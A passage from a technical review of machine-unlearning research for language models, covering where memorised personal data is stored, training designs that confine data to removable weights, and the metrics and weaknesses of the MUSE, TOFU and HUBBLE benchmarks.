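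They tested three methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that can change any weight. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT and edits layers 4 to 8, a choice based on earlier findings. MemFlex uses gradients to select parts of the model where the forget and retain data differ. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, which runs GradDiff but changes only the weights that hold the forget groups. The table shows results for e-mail addresses. The forget and retain columns give exact memorisation as a percentage, and the MMLU column gives the change in percentage points.

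| Method | 1B: forget | 1B: retain | 1B: precision | 7B: forget | 7B: retain | 7B: MMLU | 7B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

On the smaller model, SimNPO removed most of the memorised addresses and kept all the details it was meant to retain, but its precision was barely above chance. Precision was almost the same for the other fields. OracleGrad's precision is high by design, because it could change only the storage weights. It is below 1 probably because some of those weights hardly moved.

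On the larger model, SimNPO lost between 25 and 31 points on MMLU, depending on the field, while OracleGrad never lost more than 1.5. MemFlex looks as good as OracleGrad in the 7B columns, but token probabilities reveal a problem that exact memorisation misses. MemFlex still ranked every token of the retained answers first, but it gave the complete answers a probability of 0.0%, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad. A chatbot that samples its replies would therefore rarely give the answers that the model was supposed to keep.

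A precision near 0.5 was also hard for any existing method to avoid. The researchers scattered each group's weights individually across the model, and a classifier they trained to detect the sets from the weights did little better than guessing. This rules out shortcuts, but it may also leave methods with almost no signal to detect. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices by formula, so it could not have singled out scattered weights even if it had been given their locations.

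The score also undervalues small edits. A method that changed only 1% of the weights, all of them correct, would score about 0.53, because most storage weights would be tied with the non-storage weights at zero change. The researchers partly addressed this by rescoring AlphaEdit and MemFlex only within the components they can edit, but neither method's precision improved. Small edits do not explain SimNPO's poor score.

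### What returned after further training

The researchers next trained each unlearned model on the details of other invented people, which it had also memorised but which were in neither test set. They then counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their details leaked at least once in 200 attempts.

For e-mail addresses, much of the deleted information returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some after SimNPO, and the least after OracleGrad. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO held up as well as OracleGrad without using the information's location in the weights. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, which the researchers could not explain. The larger model generally leaked less, but they caution that their simple attack may work less well at that size.

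OracleGrad thus does better than SimNPO on e-mail addresses but not on the two kinds of number. The researchers describe the addresses as more predictable than licence numbers. A model that had never read about these people might guess some addresses from their names within 200 attempts, but the experiment did not include such a model. The researchers found that SimNPO and OracleGrad tended to leak the same people's details, and they suggest that some details are hard to unlearn. For addresses, easy guessing could also explain part of the overlap.

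OracleGrad also differs from SimNPO in both its training objective and the weights it may change, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of location. To do that, the researchers would have had to run GradDiff on an equally large set of wrong weights as well.

### Do the two results conflict?

Lee and colleagues made that comparison but did no further training afterwards, while *LACUNA* did the further training without the comparison, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A change elsewhere in the model can cancel an answer at the output as effectively as a change in the storage weights, yet be easier to undo because the original information is still intact. Both studies measured outputs in some form, and their findings are similar for the smaller model, where SimNPO suppressed most of the details with almost no precision.

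*Mechanistic Unlearning*, an earlier study by Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), comes closest to the missing experiment. They edited facts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, varying which components the training could change but keeping the training loss and the number of selected weights the same. One set of facts linked athletes to their sports. The researchers used probes on the hidden states to find the layers where the sport first became readable, and took these to be the layers that look the fact up. Causal tracing and a related method tended to select other components, which turn a fact already present in the hidden state into an answer.

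Edits guided by causal tracing did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which supports Hase and colleagues. But edits to the lookup layers lasted better. The old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions, or by retraining the model on half of the edited facts and testing it on the other half. If a model still looks up an athlete's sport internally, the answer can still be reached in other ways after an edit blocks one of them. The researchers had to infer which layers do the lookup, so the results are evidence that location affects durability, but they don't prove that the researchers had found where the facts are stored.

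Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, offer a reason why some edits last. In a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W$, the gradient of one weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j$$

where $\delta_i$ is the error signal reaching output $i$. If input $x_j$ is active on the deleted text but silent on the text used for further training, the gradient is zero. Training cannot move that weight, so an edit there survives.

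They turned this into a score that is high when an unlearning method mainly changed weights important for the forget set and spared those important for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned Llama models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of extraction strength that returned after further training, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. When the researchers left out models made with their own method, which prunes the weights whose change raises the score, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

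The score mostly separates methods that prune selected weights from those that adjust all of them, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks the latter only coarsely. On the one-billion-parameter model, their own method resisted extraction better than NPO but left the model less useful. Extraction strength after the strongest attack was 0.201, compared with 0.331 for NPO, and the usefulness score was 0.526, compared with 0.600.

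Their argument fits the lookup layers better than it fits *LACUNA*. The storage weights in *LACUNA* are a random sample, so they share their inputs with the weights around them and are no more likely than those weights to be inactive during further training. If location caused OracleGrad's resistance on e-mail addresses, the more likely reason is that OracleGrad altered the only weights that learned the addresses directly.

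### From imposed storage to ordinary models

Both controlled experiments fixed in advance where in the weights the information would go. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold for a model whose training could update every weight, and the same doubt applies to OracleGrad's success.

The 5% sets give some idea of how many weights memorisation needs. The researchers first tried sets of 1% and 2%, but neither model learned the personal details well enough to use. Even with 5%, both learned fewer of them than models trained without restrictions. In the larger model, 5% is roughly 300 million weights for about 200 people, which is hardly a precise location. The failures could also mean that training is inefficient when most weights cannot change, since a finished model might hold the same details in fewer weights. Either way, they do not support the idea that a model keeps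 one person's phone number in a handful of weights.

Ordinary training does not store text in random weights either. Stoehr and colleagues found that the lower layers stood out when they studied memorised paragraphs, and Chang and colleagues found that related passages depended on some of the same neurons. OracleGrad was not tested on such sharing, because the researchers had given the retain groups separate weights.

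Later work with the 7B model suggests that the best place to edit also depends on the unlearning method. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of choosing feed-forward weights, scoring each by how much the model forgot minus the damage done. The selection method that ranked first with NPO ranked eighth with SimNPO. Random choice ranked ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO, but on a dataset derived from TOFU it beat seven of the nine alternatives, much as Lee and colleagues had found.

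These methods choose whole columns of a weight matrix, and random scattering gives every column about the same share of storage weights. The better methods therefore can't have been choosing columns with more storage weights. At most, they found neurons that respond strongly to the personal details, so their better results don't show that localisation helps once storage is confined.

In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues trained invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's own weights or LoRA matrices, which are small additions to those weights. A localisation score identified which of the two had been used with an accuracy of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance. Yet NPO worked better through the LoRA matrices for 35 of 36 facts, so the better place to edit was where the fact was stored in only 17 cases. The LoRA matrices were evidently easier to edit whether or not they held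 the fact. This is a reason not to treat a good localisation score as a guide to deletion, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer chooses between two equally editable places. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is more informative about that.

### Confining text during training

*LACUNA* concedes that ordinary models may not store text in any compact place. It suggests that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to particular weights from the start. Maini and colleagues had done this for images by reserving neurons for individual examples, and newer designs apply the idea to language models.

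Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons for one topic. Text labelled as belonging to the topic updates only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled as unrelated, the method switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This was not an option for OracleGrad, because its models had also learned to use their storage weights for ordinary text.

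They tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring its biology performance to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million, so by this test the removal was as effective as never training on the material. Learning everything else took about 6% more computation. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, the reserved weights still held most of what the model learned from Spanish text that wasn't labelled as Spanish.

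A whole topic is a much coarser unit than a memorised passage. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) treat each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles as a separate unit. Each feed-forward layer of their one-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are active while the model trains on that article.

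Training separates the information without anyone specifying where it belongs. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, which interfere with details found in only one article. The article's own 100 neurons receive far fewer competing updates, so they learn such a detail first. Once the model predicts the detail well, the shared neurons have little left to learn from it. Facts repeated in many articles do build up in the shared neurons.

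To unlearn an article, the researchers stopped using its 100 neurons and activated those of the most similar article instead. They compared the result with a retrained reference model. The unlearned model lost the facts that the retrained model didn't know, and kept those that the retrained model could infer or had learned from other articles. NPO and gradient ascent damaged related facts about as fast as the target. A second model had been trained on the Harry Potter books. After unlearning them, it relearned them at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. Ten training steps were enough to reverse NPO.

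The design works only for units that the developer defined before training. No set of neurons matches a single paragraph, or a fact that appears under several titles, so the design can't remove either one separately. Ghosal and colleagues also leave open how to fine-tune such a model without mixing the units together, and they tested no model with more than one billion parameters.

In these tests the article's neurons were inactive but still in the model, so anyone with the weights and the article's title could switch them on again. The researchers note that a developer who wants the text gone from the weights can instead set those neurons to zero permanently. But each neuron in the pool is used by about 75,000 articles, and each deletion removes 1.25% of the pool. After about 55 deletions, half the pool would be gone, along with about half the neurons of every article that was supposed to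 stay.

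## Memorisation tests inside forget/retain benchmarks: MUSE and later work

Most of the studies above tested unlearned models either on a passage's wording or on facts. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on the same models and also checked for traces of the deletion. Their results show how often an unlearning method passes a prefix test but fails another test.

### Six criteria and two collections of text

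MUSE stands for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation. Three of its six criteria concern the owner of the deleted data, and the other three concern the company that runs the model.

| Criterion | For whom | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| No verbatim memorisation | Owner | Overlap between the model's continuation of a deleted passage and the true one |
| No knowledge memorisation | Owner | Overlap between its answers to questions about the deleted text and the correct answers |
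| No privacy leakage | Owner | How easily an outsider can tell deleted text from text the model never saw |
| Utility preservation | Company | Its answers to questions about retained text |
| Scalability | Company | How the scores change as the forget set grows |
| Sustainability | Company | How the scores change over several requests in a row |

The News collection consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, which the researchers divided at random into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set that no model trained on. In the Books collection, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. GPT-4 wrote the questions for both, each with a short answer that appears word for word in the text.

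For each collection, MUSE starts from a seven-billion-parameter model that had not seen the material. It fine-tunes one copy on both the forget and retain sets and another on the retain set alone. The second copy is the retrained reference model, which takes as little compute to produce as TOFU's.

The reference model was trained on the wiki but not the novels. It still scored 28.9 out of 100 on questions about the novels, because the two sources overlap. A method that lowered a model's score on these questions to zero would have removed knowledge that the company was entitled to keep.

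### The verbatim score

For the verbatim score, the model continues a passage from its opening, and the researchers compare the result with the true continuation using ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $c$ words, the model's text $n$ words and the true text $m$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

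Suppose the true continuation is "the key is under the blue mat" and the model writes "the key was under the mat". Five words match in order, so the score is $10/13 \approx 0.77$. An exact-match test would count this as a failed extraction.

The tolerance means that a model can score above zero on text it was not trained on, since any two pieces of English prose share some words. The reference models, which were not trained on the deleted text, scored 20.8 on News and 14.3 on Books. A method meets the criterion if its score is no higher than the reference model's.

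### The privacy-leakage score

The privacy score relies on a membership test, which uses a model's predictions to estimate whether it was trained on a given text. Lee, Huang and colleagues used Min-K% Prob, which is calculated from only the text's least probable tokens. Text from the training data should contain few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

They apply the test to pairs of one deleted and one held-out text. Let $A$ be the share of pairs in which the deleted text looks less familiar to the model. The score compares this share for the unlearned model with the share for the retrained one:

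$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

On News, $A$ was 0.47 for the retrained model, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Before unlearning, $A$ was almost zero because the deleted articles nearly always looked more familiar, so the score was about −100%. If they always looked less familiar, $A$ would be 1 and the score would be $(1-0.47)/0.47$, or about +113%. The researchers accept scores between −5% and 5%. A model that suppresses the deleted articles too much therefore fails both this test and Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's count of passages at both extremes.

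### Passing the prefix test and failing another

The table shows some of the results. All figures are percentages. "Retained" is the score on questions about the retain set.

| Collection and model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News: retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
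| News: NPO with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| News: NPO held close to the original on retained text | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Books: before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books: retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books: Eldan and Russinovich's method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

NPO with training on retained text is the clearest case. Judged by the prefix test alone, it removed the articles completely. But the model answered questions about them far better than the retrained model did, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two knowledge scores do not overlap (47.5 to 61.5 against 26.8 to 39.5). By its privacy score, a deleted article looked less familiar than an unseen one in about 97 of 100 pairs, so an outsider could easily tell which articles the company had removed.

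The verbatim score of 1.2 is itself a sign of over-suppression, since the retrained model scores 20.8. MUSE's prefix test, like Jang and colleagues' thresholds, has no lower limit, so it does not penalise this.

Of the eight methods tested on News, gradient ascent came closest to zero on privacy leakage, but the model could no longer answer any question. It probably predicted all text about equally badly, so deleted articles could not be distinguished from unseen ones. An unusable model can therefore score well even on a measure that penalises both kinds of error, so evaluators also need to check what the model can still do. The stopping rule may have made the collapse worse, because the researchers checked the model only after each full pass over the 800,000-token forget set, and gradient ascent had made it unusable by the end of the first pass.

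On Books, the results for Eldan and Russinovich's method disagree in a different way. The method lowers the probability of tokens that become more likely when the model trains further on the novels. The model almost stopped reciting them, though its verbatim score narrowly missed the reference level. It also kept nearly all its knowledge of the plot, which MUSE counts as a failure on knowledge. Russinovich and Salem later aimed for this combination.

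Performance on retained questions also fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and as the researchers unlearned four sets of 0.8 million tokens one after another. Jang and colleagues had unlearned four groups of passages in succession with almost no damage, but each group had only 6,400 tokens, less than a hundredth of one MUSE request.

### TOFU's forget quality

In many memorisation tests, a lower probability for the deleted text counts as a better result. TOFU's main measure instead compares the unlearned model's probabilities with those of a retrained model.

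Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, set out how it works. For each question $q$ about a deleted author, the tester has a reworded version $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of similar but wrong answers. The truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

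The exponents turn each answer's probability into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Suppose a model trained on text about the author gives the correct answer 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3. Its truth ratio is 0.5. A model never trained on that text might give all of them 0.3, for a ratio of 1. If an unlearning method lowers the correct answer to 0.05 and leaves the wrong ones at 0.3, the ratio is 6. A test that scored models by how low the correct answer's probability is would rate this last model best, but by TOFU's measure it is also wrong, because its ratio is well above 1, whereas the first model's is below 1.

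The tester calculates the ratio for every question with both the unlearned and the retrained model, then compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F(r)$ is the share of ratios no greater than $r$, the test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_r \big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retrained}}(r)\big|$$

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. A high value means the test detected no clear difference.

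A high p-value is weak evidence that two models are the same, because it also depends on the number of questions. The test uses 40 questions when 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors are removed, and 400 when 10% are removed. With 40 questions, the test rejects a match at the usual 5% level only if the gap reaches about 0.30, but with 400 a gap of about 0.10 is enough. Unlearning of the same quality can therefore pass when 1% of the authors are removed but fail when 10% are.

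The ratio also stays the same if a method lowers the probabilities of correct and wrong answers by the same factor. *TOFU* (2024) recognises that forget quality alone does not identify a working model. It states that the test should fail to distinguish the retrained model from a random one on the forget set, since neither was trained on that data. The same comparison on the retain set should produce a low p-value, which distinguishes the random model from the retrained one.

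Cho and colleagues found that forget quality changes significantly when the tester uses the original wording of the correct answer instead of the reworded one. Unlearning usually trains against the original wording, so that wording may lose more probability than a paraphrase. They propose comparing the whole range of outputs from the two models instead of scoring a few reference answers. Researchers still use forget quality; Kim and colleagues reported it in September 2026 for TOFU and for a second dataset, where the facts to forget came from an invented sales contract.

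### Small changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues, whose survey of 72 papers showed how dominant forget/retain benchmarks are, also tested how much the results depend on the exact questions. They used no adversarial prompts, only questions that an ordinary user might ask.

One experiment used multiple-choice questions from the retain set of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The researchers replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in the biology texts used for unlearning. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct. If a model understands the questions, its accuracy should stay the same or rise slightly after the change, and the original model's accuracy generally rose.

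A model treated with RMU, which scrambles hidden states, lost only one percentage point overall on the original retain questions (57.1% against 58.1%). On the altered ones, its accuracy fell by 28% overall and by nearly 30% in college biology, to about the level of guessing. The virus's name was apparently enough to trigger the scrambling. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every category. This damage didn't show up on the ordinary benchmark because its retain questions rarely mention anything from the forget set.

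The second experiment tested ECO, which trains a classifier to recognise questions on forbidden topics and distorts those questions before the model processes them. The classifier was perfect on WMDP, but it had learned to recognise a feature of the test. The testing software puts a sentence naming the topic in front of every question, and the retain topics generally come from datasets with "college" in their names. When Thaker and colleagues removed the sentence, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than a coin toss.

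On TOFU, the researchers combined a question about a deleted author and a question about a retained author in one prompt. A model trained to refuse turned down both, while ECO answered both correctly, although it was supposed to block the first. A retrained model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. Gradient ascent, which looks worse on the normal benchmark, did well on the retained questions in these pairs.

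TOFU is also easy to pass without unlearning anything. Nearly every question-answer pair contains the author's full name, so the researchers wrote a filter that refuses whenever a deleted author's name appears. The filter blocked every question about the deleted authors when the task was to remove 1% or 5% of them, and 99.7% when it was 10%, missing one question whose answer gave only a surname. The model still answered all the retained questions correctly.

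Memorisation tests share some of this weakness, as Huang, Yang and Potts showed with altered prefixes. A filter that blocks only exact copies of a book would also pass an exact-match test but miss a copy with one comma changed. Memorisation tests leave less room for overfitting in one respect, because they can test the very passage someone wants removed, whereas a benchmark's questions only sample what a user might ask about a topic. The tester mainly has to vary the prompts that might lead to the passage.

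Hidden damage is harder to rule out because most of the memorisation studies above tested deleted and retained text in separate prompts. A model that had learned to avoid a deleted novel might, for example, fail to summarise an entire review that quotes it. Mixing deleted and retained text in the same prompt would reveal this, as it did for RMU.

### Testing the scores themselves

The choice of score matters as well as the questions. Extraction strength and exact memorisation performed best in Dorna and colleagues' comparison of 12 scores, described earlier. The full results also cover the scores used by TOFU and MUSE.

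The first check was whether a score could be used to distinguish models that had learned TOFU's facts from models that had not. To make this harder, the researchers presented the facts in different forms, such as a biography instead of questions and answers, and trained the second group on similar material that omitted the facts.

They then checked whether a score that indicates forgetting still does so after changes to the model. One change was compression to four bits per weight, which adds no information, so a rise in the score means that the earlier reading was too optimistic. The other was further training on the deleted facts. Here they compared how much the score rose for the unlearned model and for a retrained one:

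$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{rise for the retrained model}}{\text{rise for the unlearned model}}\right)$$

If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model recovered twice as much from the same training, so it probably still held something that the score had not detected. The researchers applied these checks to about 400 unlearned models, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness or that had not forgotten according to the score being tested.

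| Score | Tells the two groups apart | Stable under compression | Stable under retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
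| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The truth ratio, in a version adapted to measure knowledge, was the best at telling the groups apart but did poorly after retraining. Plain probability was mediocre on every measure. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so much of an answer's probability depends on phrasing that any model could predict, which may blur the difference between the groups. The reworded answer's score was almost perfectly stable under retraining, but this alone is weak evidence of a good metric, because a score that barely reacts to anything is also stable. The overall figure therefore requires good results on both parts.

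Min-K%, the membership test behind MUSE's privacy score, separated the groups well, but its results often changed after compression. Dorna and colleagues therefore warn against relying on membership tests alone.

They also ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and usefulness. This ranking is flawed because the forgetting score keeps rising as a model produces less of the deleted material. The retrained model, which represents perfect unlearning, therefore gets only 0.31 for forgetting and 0.58 overall. GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting but came last because it scored only 0.003 for privacy. However, a method with 0.6 for forgetting, 0.8 for privacy and 0.9 for usefulness would score about 0.74 and outrank the retrained model. The researchers note that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings.

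### Hubble: inserted text and a reference for pretraining

TOFU and MUSE fine-tune a finished model on the text it will later be made to forget. Real deletion requests mostly concern text from a model's pretraining, where it was mixed in with other data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in *HUBBLE* to reproduce this situation.

They trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each came in two versions, one trained on ordinary web text and one on the same text with additions such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly chose how often each addition appeared, from 0 to 256 times, and removed 7,540 web documents that matched any of them. The additions made up 0.016% of the larger training set. The project took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, which helps to explain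 why few others have such a reference model.

The version trained without the added passages shows how a model of the same design behaves when it has never seen them. The inserted passages were chosen at random, so a difference between inserted and omitted passages cannot come from one group being easier to predict. Many of the memorisation studies above lacked this control.

For the unlearning test, the researchers tried to remove half of the passages and biographies that the largest model had seen 256 times, while keeping the other half. The two halves differ only by chance, so a method can't succeed by suppressing a topic or a style. RMU and two other methods all failed, because every setting tried also damaged the half that was supposed to stay. Using that half as the retain set during unlearning did not fix this, and two of the methods did worse with it. *LACUNA* later set an easier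 task, in which the details to forget and the details to keep were of different types.

Whether these models appear to have memorised a passage also depends on the score used. The eight-billion-parameter model's loss was significantly lower on Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its 100 billion training tokens than on unseen passages. Exact extraction showed no difference until passages had appeared 16 times, so a tester who used only extraction would have reported that the model had not memorised the passages with four copies.

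Membership tests can be unreliable for text that a model has seen only once. In the largest model tested on passages from little-known books, Min-K% separated inserted from omitted text with an accuracy of 0.54 after one copy, 0.73 after 16 copies and 1.0 after 256, where 0.5 is chance. MUSE's models made five passes over the articles at the end of training, which makes the articles easy to detect. A privacy score close to zero would mean much less for text that appeared once among hundreds of billions of training tokens, because the score would have been close to zero before unlearning too.

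Another pair of models was trained on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. For people who appeared often, the larger of the two recalled personal details better than the model trained on exact copies when given only a person's name. The paraphrases gave the model no fixed wording to memorise, so a prefix test on any single version could easily miss the details it had learned.

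### What belongs in the forget set

In all these benchmarks, the researchers know exactly which text to remove. But someone who asks a company to stop its chatbot reciting a song does not know where the lyrics appear in the training data. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied how to turn such a request into a forget set, using 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books.

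Removing the official copy of a work from training data leaves much of its text behind in other documents. In one collection of training text, the researchers found parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents. Elsewhere on the web, the lyrics appear in program code, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. New works can also contain old text. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd matched seven-word sequences in data from before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Liu and colleagues had already shown that models can complete passages even after every exact copy is removed.

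For each of six models, the researchers chose 50 works to suppress. They divided each work into overlapping windows, each with a 100-character prefix and a 100-character suffix, and counted a window as extractable if the suffix had a probability of at least 0.001 given the prefix. They built forget sets by searching training data for text that resembled or matched the works. As an extreme case, they also used the test windows themselves as a forget set. The table shows averages after unlearning with SimNPO.

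| Source of the forget set | Fall in extractable windows, requested works | Fall, other works | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, main training data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, later training data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 |
| The test windows | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 |

None of the forget sets limited suppression to the requested works. The sets built from searches suppressed other works slightly more than the requested ones, and even training on the exact test text removed most of what the model could recite from other works.

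The weak results also depended on the unlearning method. On three of the models, using the sets from the first search, SimNPO reduced extraction of the requested works by 10.5%, while UNDIAL, the method of Dong and colleagues, reduced it by 98.2%. UNDIAL also reduced extraction of the other works by 83.5%. With the test windows, it reduced extraction by 100% for the requested works and 84.1% for the others. Since the rough search worked almost as well as the exact text, and extraction of the other works also fell sharply, the model has probably learned to stop reciting in general. The researchers instead suggest that songs and books share much of the text that supports them in the training data.

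A company that would rather its chatbot recited nothing might accept this loss. With UNDIAL and the test windows, general ability did not fall, and accuracy on factual questions about the works dropped by only 2.6 points. But most of the 50 books are free of copyright, so users can legitimately ask for exact passages from them. A prefix test on the requested works alone would have shown complete success without detecting this loss.

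### When the reference model leaks

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (NeurIPS 2025) shows that the retrained model, used throughout as the standard for correct unlearning, does not guarantee privacy. Someone with access to the probabilities of both the original model and one retrained without the deleted data can compare them to find patterns in what the developer removed. Using these patterns made extraction considerably more successful on data from MUSE, TOFU and WMDP, in some cases doubling the success rate. Results were similar with simulated medical records.

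The retrained model contains no information about the deleted data, so the leak comes from comparing it with the original. The original already held the data, but an attacker with only that model would not know which of its many memorised texts to look for. A deletion request can therefore draw attention to the records it was meant to protect. This is a practical risk for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall copies of the old version after publishing a corrected one.

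Retraining without the deleted data remains a sensible standard for judging whether a single model still carries that data's influence. It does not show that the data is safe from an attacker who also has the original model, because even an unlearned model that matched the retrained one perfectly would differ from the original in the same ways, and the attacker could use those differences. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* recommends that evaluations account for attackers who have earlier versions of a model. None of MUSE's six criteria does this, because its privacy test uses only the unlearned model.
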